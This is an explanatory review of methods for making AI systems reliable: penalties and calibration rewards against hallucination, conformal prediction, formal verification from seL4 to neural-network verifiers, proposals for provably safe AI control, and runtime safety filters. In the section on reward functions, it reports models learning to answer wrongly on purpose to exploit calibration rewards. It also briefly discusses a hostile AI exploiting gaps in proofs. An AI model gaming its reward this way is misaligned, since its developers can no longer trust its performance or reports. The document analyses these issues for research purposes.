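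They proposed telling the model a confidence target $t$ with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, it expects to earn

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. The penalty is 1 at a target of 50 per cent, 3 at 75 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. (The 2025 preprint misprints the middle figure as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67 per cent.)

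This is Chow's rule. "I don't know" scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores $1+t/(1-t)=1/(1-t)$ less. The ratio of these losses, $C_r/C_e$, is $1-t$, so Chow's threshold $1-C_r/C_e$ is $t$. Only the notation is confusing, since Chow's $t$ is $1-t$ here.

The 2025 preprint doesn't cite Chow. In the version published in *Nature* seven months later, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call error penalties the "classic approach" and cite his 1970 paper. Even in the preprint, they didn't present the penalties as their own idea. They pointed to school and university entrance exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, and to earlier research on hallucination. Chow's rule had therefore reached them indirectly, so it counts as absorbed and credited late, rather than reinvented.

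They claimed two additions: stating the penalty in the question and putting it into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. To test the first, they gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

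| Model | Plain accuracy | Wrong answers lose 1 point, model not told | Wrong answers lose 1 point, model told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. With a penalty, the safeguard helps every model, whether or not the model is told about it, so most of the case for adopting the safeguard comes from Chow's part of the scheme. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the safeguard, because the model guessed less.

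Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard improved accuracy when they told models there was no penalty. That comparison is weaker because it used a different safeguard, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, although they had been told the rules, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

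### What training does to a model's confidence

Language models start out fairly well calibrated. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and its penalty is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the word that came next. This logarithmic score is proper too, so pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

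Kalai and colleagues proved that this kind of calibration produces falsehoods. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen once to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. A model that imitates how often people state birthdays will therefore state many that it cannot have learned from that text, and it should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong. A model that avoided these errors would have to depart from the statistics of its training text. It could still be calibrated in the forecaster's sense, because the theorem concerns how often the model produces a given text, not the confidence it expresses.

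Later training tends to worsen a model's initial calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Some deterioration is expected. If option A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and option B has 40 per cent, a model that maximises its expected reward should choose A every time. Its probability for A then goes to 100 per cent, though A is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Information about the uncertainty may survive elsewhere in the network, but the output probabilities no longer reflect it.

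It is less clear that rewarding flattery worsens calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to agree with wrong answers planted in its prompts, with a bonus for confident language. He then measured its expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.38$).

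The title therefore overstates the result. After a standard statistical correction, the sycophantic model even had a lower calibration error than the original model, 0.042 against 0.060. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since the model had resisted planted errors in two of three sample prompts before training. Even if so, the study is not evidence that sycophancy training destroys calibration.

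### Paying for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence has no effect on its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

$$R = y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The best confidence to state is $q=p$, which leaves $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

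The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
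| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR's calibration error is 0.03, but a model with the same accuracy could reach zero by claiming 62 per cent confidence in every answer, like the forecaster who always says 30 per cent. That model's Brier score would be $0.62 \times 0.38 \approx 0.24$, and RLCR's 0.21 is only about a tenth lower. Most of RLCR's improvement over ordinary training comes from claiming less confidence overall, and a smaller part comes from assigning lower confidence to the answers more likely to be wrong.

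An independent rerun supports this reading. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same base model with RLCR on mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary training, RLCR lowered calibration error on mathematics from 0.40 to 0.22 and accuracy from 56.9 to 54.8 per cent. The Brier score was 0.25, no better than stating 55 per cent every time. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model it was 0.17, well below the 0.22 that a constant confidence would give, so RLCR can teach a model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a third model, accuracy fell more, from 59.5 to 52.1 per cent. Lee and Lee were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune RLCR carefully.

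RLCR is Chow's rule averaged over every possible threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues derived it this way from the scheme with confidence targets in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An equivalent form of that scheme gives 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ is at least $t$. Averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1, the reward is $q+(1-q^2)/2$ if its answer is right and $(1-q^2)/2$ if it is wrong. Doubling both and subtracting 1 gives RLCR's rewards, $2q-q^2$ and $-q^2$. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scores for yes-or-no events are, quite generally, averages of this kind.

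The averaging matters in practice. When Wu and colleagues trained a small model with a different stated target on each question, it hardly adjusted its answers to the target and abstained too often, even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They got better results when the model stated its confidence and they applied the thresholds afterwards.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The logarithmic score is proper and widely used, so it might seem to be an equally good penalty. But if a model's best answer is right with probability $p$, and it reports this honestly, a correctness reward combined with the log score earns it

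$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average. At $p=0.5$ that is −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, because the model has predicted its own failure perfectly. Failing on purpose pays whenever $p$ is below about 0.65.

A bigger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but can't remove it. Near $p=0$ the logarithm is infinitely steep, so the penalty for uncertainty always grows faster than the reward for a small chance of success. Damani and colleagues therefore required a bounded score, but a bound alone is not enough. With twice the Brier penalty, the best answer given with honest confidence earns $2p^2-p$ on average, which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and one half.

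*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that models do learn to exploit such rewards, a form of specification gaming. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several rewards and compared its accuracy under each. For the paragraph questions in the table, they removed two source paragraphs at random.

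| Reward | Failing on purpose pays if | Easier advanced mathematics | Easy paragraph questions | Hard paragraph questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | never | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | $p<0.5$ | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | $p<0.65$ | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

On the paragraph questions, the model lost a larger share of its right answers on the hard questions than on the easy ones. Some of its replies were "Unknown", with a confidence of zero. That might be a good reply when the relevant paragraph is missing, but the scoring counted it as wrong. A missing paragraph doesn't explain the drop on the mathematics problems, where the model went from solving half of the easier ones to solving none.

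The incentive doesn't always lead to the behaviour. On another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, even on problems the model solved only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will learn the behaviour.

They also found the exact condition that rules it out. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Suppose the reward is proper, $f$ never falls as confidence rises and $g$ never rises. An honest model expects $p f(p)+(1-p)g(p)$, and under a proper reward the slope of this expression is $f(p)-g(p)$. A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as $f$ is at least as large as $g$. Because the gap between them can only widen as confidence rises, it is enough to check the bottom of the scale:

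$$f(0)\ge g(0).$$

When the model states zero confidence, a right answer must get at least as high a reward as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition, because both get 0. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers the right answer's reward to −1, and using the log score lowers it to minus infinity. A developer can make the log score meet the condition by scaling it down and forbidding confidences very close to 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues tried a scaled-down version, and accuracy held up on all their question sets.

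The condition removes the incentive to fail but doesn't guarantee good training. A model trained with one reward that satisfies it, which heavily penalises overconfidence, scored only 33.1 per cent on the easier advanced mathematics problems.

Much of this work applies old statistics to a new use, and the researchers mostly acknowledge it. Damani and colleagues cite Brier and the modern literature on scoring rules. Tan and colleagues trace the combination of a proper score with a bonus for correctness to a 1966 article in *Psychometrika* by Emir Shuford and colleagues, who also described a truncated logarithmic score. Proper scoring rules are among the clearest cases of absorption, but researchers had to rediscover the danger of letting a forecaster influence the event. Unlike a meteorologist, who can't change the weather to improve her score, a language model chooses the answer to which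 it then assigns a confidence.

### Conformal prediction

Calibrated rewards encourage good confidence estimates but don't guarantee them. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, gives a guarantee even if the underlying model is poor. It produces a list of answers that has, for example, a 90 per cent probability of containing the right one, instead of a single answer with a probability.

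A developer takes 99 past questions with known answers and gives each right answer a strangeness score, such as one minus the probability the model gave it. She finds the 90th lowest score. For a new question, she lists every answer whose score is no higher than that. If the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely, the new right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the answer on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though the list will be longer.

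Safety-related work has also used this method. In 2024 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used it to decide when a language model should abstain from answering, and Kalai and colleagues cite them.

The conformal guarantee needs no model of the world, but it does assume exchangeability, which is a strong assumption. The assumption fails if people ask different questions after a product's release, if the system's own answers change what they ask, or if an attacker picks the questions. Foster and Vohra's forecaster doesn't need this assumption, but it must be given the outcome after every forecast. The conformal guarantee is also an average over questions. If 80 per cent of questions are easy and the list always contains the right answer to those, it can miss the right answer to half of the hard ones and still meet a 90 per cent guarantee.

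## Formal verification: what a proof about a system guarantees

Formal verification aims to rule out a particular error completely. Conformal prediction is little help for this because it accepts a known share of errors. A verification claim has three parts: a mathematical model $M$ of how the system behaves, a specification $\varphi$ of what it must do, and a proof that every possible run of $M$ satisfies $\varphi$ (written $M \models \varphi$).

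Suppose engineers prove, without error, that a lift never opens its doors between floors. If their model assumes that the position sensor is always right, the lift can still open them there when the sensor is dirty. The specification may also be too weak, since a lift that never opens its doors at all would meet it (vacuous satisfaction).

### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4* (2009), proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification requires, whatever inputs they receive. They assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct.

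On some types of processor, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain, including these:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | a programmer made a mistake there |
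| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | a chip is faulty, or a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory |
| No other device misuses its direct access to memory | a network card overwrites part of the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | a program works out a secret from how long an operation takes |

The developers know the last assumption is false. Their proof that secrets don't leak covers what the kernel stores but not how long its operations take. Another weak point is virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. It also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers proved the conditions they thought this required, but the proof checker can't be used to confirm that they included every necessary condition.

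A list like this is useful in itself, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few points instead of thousands of lines of code. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

### Proving something about a neural network

The programmers who wrote seL4 can explain why they wrote its code as they did, which helps people prove things about it. A neural network's weights come from training instead, but the network is also a formula, so a verifier can use it directly as the mathematical model.

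Many networks are built from neurons called ReLUs, which compute $\max(0,z)$, passing on a positive number and turning a negative one into zero. Apart from its ReLUs, such a network is a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But each ReLU creates two cases, so $n$ ReLUs can create up to $2^n$ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as a major obstacle to verification.

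Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons $a = \max(0,x)$ and $b = \max(0,-x)$, and an output $y = a + b$. An engineer wants to prove that $y \le 1$. Bounding each neuron separately is quick, but it only proves that $y \le 2$, because each neuron can be as large as 1. Splitting on the sign of $x$ proves the tighter bound. If $x$ is positive or zero, $b = 0$ and $y = x \le 1$. If $x$ is negative, $a = 0$ and $y = -x \le 1$.

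The networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each had 300 ReLUs. Splitting every ReLU into its two cases was infeasible because it would produce $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that avoids most of the splitting and applied it to networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and repairs the mismatch as it searches. In the small example, it might start with $x = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, which gives $y = 1.5$. But $b$ should be 0 when $x = 1$, and correcting it lowers $y$ to 1. If repairs to a ReLU keep failing, the solver considers that ReLU's two cases separately. If no case contains a counterexample,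 the solver has proved the requirement.

For ACAS Xu, a typical requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every combination of speeds and distances in the stated range. It doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds.

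### How large a network can be

Verification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The networks entered in 2026 had from about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved or refuted 94 per cent of the requirements in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). It computes bounds quickly on graphics processors and splits cases where the bounds are too loose.

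This result is weak evidence about large networks. Only 18 of the requirements concerned the network with 138 million parameters, while 1,080 concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000. The competition also included two image classifiers based on transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, and they had at most 76,000 parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

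Most of the image requirements are also modest. They state that a network's answer $c$ for a particular picture $x_0$ must not change if every colour value moves by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for all } j \ne c \text{ and all } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for answer $j$. A proof of this for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle.

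Even this takes a lot of computation to prove. One network, trained to be easy to verify, classified 84 per cent of small photographs correctly. For 66 per cent, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct when colour values on a scale of 0 to 255 changed by up to 2. A wider network classified 85 per cent correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60 per cent. It ran out of time on 14 per cent of the photographs for the wider network and 7 per cent for the first, which could account for the whole difference in what it proved. When changes of up to 8 were allowed, a network trained for that range classified 57 per cent correctly, and the answer could be proved to stay correct for 35 per cent.

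Verifiers have bugs too. The competition organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from an early prototype. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round the results. Ladner and colleagues had to write rules for borderline counterexamples that could appear or disappear with rounding.

### The objections of 1979 and 1988

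Most criticism of verification is older than any of these tools. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail. Their main argument rests on three premises:

1. People come to believe a theorem because mathematicians have read its proof, explained it to each other, generalised it and used it.
2. Proofs about programs are so long and tedious that nobody will do this with them.
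3. Fully automatic verifiers are "out of the question", and trusting one would be blind faith.

They had good evidence for the premise about mathematics. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before someone found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group reached contradictory results about the same object, exchanged proofs, and found no mistake in either. The premise about tedium is also right, because few people enjoy reading machine-checked proofs.

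The premise about machines turned out to be wrong. A computer can easily check each step of a proof, even though finding the proof is often hard. seL4's developers used a proof assistant designed so that only a small part of its code has to be correct for its results to be trustworthy. Many projects use and examine that code, so the social process now applies to the checker instead of to every proof.

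De Millo and colleagues also made arguments that don't depend on who reads the proof. People's wishes are informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other informally. Specifications of real systems are long and change constantly. The French national railway's payroll, for instance, had more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof is also worth less if the same people adjust the program and the specification until they match, because neither is then an independent check on the other.

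They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a program can't fail remove the safeguards that would have limited the damage. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who has worked on verification for decades, answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor* later that year. He has since written that the paper made excellent observations but presented the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view that only naive enthusiasts held, though he added that there were quite a few of them.

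The philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in a physical machine. Deductive proof applies to logical structures, but only experiment can show whether a machine behaves like one, so no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

Verification researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer had misrepresented their aim, which was never an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a five-line refutation of the claim that nobody can verify a real program. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and one can prove in a single step that any program meets a specification that is always true. The refutation doesn't address Fetzer's worry about performance, because such a specification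 doesn't constrain performance.

Fetzer's argument is sound if "guarantee" means certainty about a physical machine, and seL4's developers accept as much in their list of assumptions. Proofs can still be useful, just as calculations about a bridge can be useful even though they describe an idealised bridge. People can measure how much a proof improves a real system.

### Bugs in verified systems

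In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and deliberately duplicating messages, losing messages and interrupting disk operations.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
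|---|---|---|
| Handwritten code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | the server expected each request to arrive in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | after a crash of the prover, the tool reported that any program was correct |
| Specification | 2 | a check tested a condition that was always true at that point |
| Verified protocols | 0 | none |

The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with proofs and found none in their protocols. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are much larger and have far more users. Three prototypes are a small sample, but finding no protocol bugs in a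 long search is good evidence that the proofs worked.

Fetzer's distinction predicts where the 11 bugs occurred, which was in the connection between the verified code and the real system. The proofs described an idealised network, disk or memory, and the real one behaved differently. In one case, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not model memory limits and so could not rule this failure out.

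The informal step that De Millo and colleagues described also caused problems. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of a system called IronFleet so that the server could carry out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they hadn't meant the specification to rule this out. The two groups meant different things by "linearizability", the standard term for the property in question.

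Verification therefore did much better than its critics expected in 1979, but only for the parts it covered. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no bugs in its connecting code. A proof also acts as a second check on the programmer, since a verified component can have a bug only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

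### Proofs as a way to control AI

Safety researchers have more ambitious aims for formal verification. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using it to control AI systems more capable than people. The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI can write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a simple trusted checker can then accept or reject the proof. This works however clever the AI is, because no AI can prove a false statement.

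Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis, comes with a safety proof that the computer checks before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware. Graphics processors would run only programs with proofs, and machines that make DNA would make only designs with a proof of safety. People would remain responsible for the specifications, with help from AI.

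They expected most of the proved programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. An AI would discover how to do something and then rewrite its method as code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave a small example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automatic method turned the network into a Python program, and a verifier proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. But addition has an exact definition that everyone accepts, and there is no comparable formula for recognising a pedestrian.

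*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader programme with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These are the traditional three, except that the model must include the AI's surroundings as well as the AI. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell, along with established verification researchers such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, a co-developer of Reluplex. Formal verification therefore counts as absorbed, partly because verification researchers joined the work.

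Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proved upper limit $\delta$ on the probability of breaking the specification, instead of a proof that this never happens. What such a limit implies about the real world depends on the other parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + p_M + p_S + p_V .$$

Here $p_M$ is the chance of an event that the model leaves out, $p_S$ the chance that the specification allows something harmful, and $p_V$ the chance that the verifier accepts a false proof. If $\delta$ is one in a million but $p_M$ is 5 per cent, the guarantee only limits the risk to a little over 5 per cent. To reduce $p_M$, they propose using many possible models and overestimating the AI's effects where possible, much as robust planners use uncertainty sets.

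They argue against relying on tests because the world may change afterwards. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without failing, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, unless other drivers start to treat such cars more aggressively. Even if nothing changes, the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million without failing. Being 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per million would take about three million failure-free miles.

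They also point out that about 25 per cent of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. De Millo and colleagues had used bridges to argue the opposite, that engineers build reliable things without being able to prove they will stand. Both are right, since theory made bridges much safer without proving that any particular bridge is safe.

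### Dickson's critique and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argued that this programme won't give strong guarantees against serious AI threats in the near term. Its example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. If proofs had eliminated all the software risk, about 40 per cent of missions would still have failed.

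Dickson also doubted that anyone could build the necessary models. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person could require simulating 36 trillion more complicated cells for years. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the person's body that nobody can collect. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk to other safety researchers, the speaker made a similar objection about DNA but welcomed verified software as a useful addition to safety work.

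One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a much harder goal than the one proposed, since proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain known pathogens doesn't require a model of the human body. This is a fair correction, and the narrower goal seems achievable. But it would protect only against those known pathogens, and Dickson was most concerned about new ones.

Omohundro defended the plan in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones, and that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. Another participant objected that nobody can predict from that physics alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead rely on approximations tested for a particular use. This objection matters more for verification than whether the physics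 is complete, because each approximation adds an assumption that a proof can't establish. But it isn't fatal, since seL4's proof is valuable even though its hardware model is also an approximation.

A supporter of proof-carrying code raised a harder problem. A programmer can specify that a program must never run two motors in opposite directions. But a program might also send a sequence of ordinary, permitted requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To prove that it never does this, the programmer would have to specify every way it might harm any other system. Omohundro had a narrower aim. When a different participant asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks.

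Some of these arguments repeat the old ones, while others are new.

| Argument | In 1979 or 1988 | In the debate since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs describe models, not machines | Fetzer's main point | Dickson repeats it, with Mars landers and self-driving cars |
| Turning wishes into a specification is an informal step | De Millo and colleagues | critics repeat it for "harm" and "misinformation" |
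| Real systems are too complicated | De Millo and colleagues, about software | Dickson extends it to bodies and societies |
| Nobody will read the proofs | De Millo and colleagues' main point | mostly gone, because machines check them |
| Users can't tell whether the proof describes the machine in front of them | absent | new, from Dickson |
| One would have to list every way of harming other systems | absent | new, from the discussion |
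| AI will help with proofs but not with models or specifications | absent | new, from Dickson |

Dickson's 14 references include neither of the old papers. But he describes the limits of verification as common knowledge among engineers and cites recent surveys by verification researchers, so he probably absorbed Fetzer's point without knowing its source.

AI safety work on verification also assumes an intelligent opponent. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of safety exists, a hostile AI will probably find a weakness and exploit it. The same reasoning applies to whatever a proof leaves out. For example, seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks, which would rarely matter by accident but which a capable attacker would look for.

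### When proofs become cheap

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. AI has since made proving code correct far easier. In September 2026, dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher completed the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October, Axiom Math (2026) announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof of that theorem runs to about 15,000 pages.

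The work on finite simple groups exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. This partly supports De Millo and colleagues, because mathematicians had reached a true theorem through reading and discussion, even though they had missed some mistakes. But in the same work a machine checked a proof too long for almost anyone to read, which De Millo and colleagues had thought could add nothing to people's confidence.

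AI can also write verification software. Two people using Anthropic's Claude Code for two months wrote Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 requirements, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

However, mathematics is the easiest case for verification. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. That sentence is the whole specification, and the theorem is about the numbers themselves, so the proof doesn't rely on a model of the physical world that could be wrong. In the inequality for the risk of harm, $p_M$ is therefore zero and $p_S$ is close to zero. For an AI system acting in the world, these two terms are likely to be the largest, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't directly reduce them.

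Proofs that took little effort to produce would still have helped with most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. Verifying the code that connects a verified program to its surroundings requires models of networks, disks and memory, but people designed these, so they can work out the rules and write them down. A team that could produce proofs easily could keep verifying more of the surrounding code, as IronFleet's developers did by hand. This approach fails when the surroundings are a human body or an election, because nobody has such rules to write down.

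Verification can also help test a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disabled parts of IronFleet at random and tried to verify what was left. If a program still passes after losing a function that people need, the specification is missing something. Finding a change that removed the protection against duplicate requests took an average of 18 attempts in one part of the program and 8,015 in another. With so many attempts, the time each verification takes matters a great deal.

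The 1979 warning about independence becomes more important when AI writes the proofs. If one AI writes both the program and the specification, it can put the same misunderstanding into each, and the proof will succeed anyway. Having someone else write the specification makes this less likely. Engineers can also check a proof's assumptions while the system runs, which might reveal the lift's dirty sensor before the doors open.

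## Safety filters: keeping a running system inside a safe set

A safety filter checks a controller's actions one at a time while the system runs. It passes most of them through unchanged, but overrides any that would take the system out of a set known to be safe. Engineers then don't have to prove in advance that a complicated controller never makes a dangerous move. The controller can be anything, including a person.

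In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A filter that the air force had added to its jets less than two years earlier detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

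### A car and a wall

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it is going to crash. It is still in what Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set, the states that break no rule at this moment. A filter therefore has to keep the system inside a safe set, which is an invariant set that contains no forbidden states. A set of states is invariant if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside the set.

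Let the car be at distance $d$ from the wall, moving towards it at speed $v$, with maximum braking $a$. Stopping takes $v/a$ seconds and covers $v^2/(2a)$, so the car is recoverable only if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} .$$

On a dry road, the braking deceleration $a$ is about 8 m/s². A car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s (72 km/h), 100 metres from 40 m/s, and about 125 metres from 100 miles an hour. Two feet from the wall, a car can stop in time only if it is going about 3 m/s or slower.

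The spare distance is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. Under full braking, $d$ and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate $v$, so $h$ stays constant until the car stops, and the set $h \ge 0$ is invariant. It is also the largest safe set, because a car with negative $h$ hits the wall whatever the driver does. As with Doyle's controllers, this guarantee depends on the model. If a wet road cuts braking to 6 m/s², a car that starts braking at 20 m/s, 25 metres from the wall, hits it at 10 m/s.

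### Computing the set or limiting the margin

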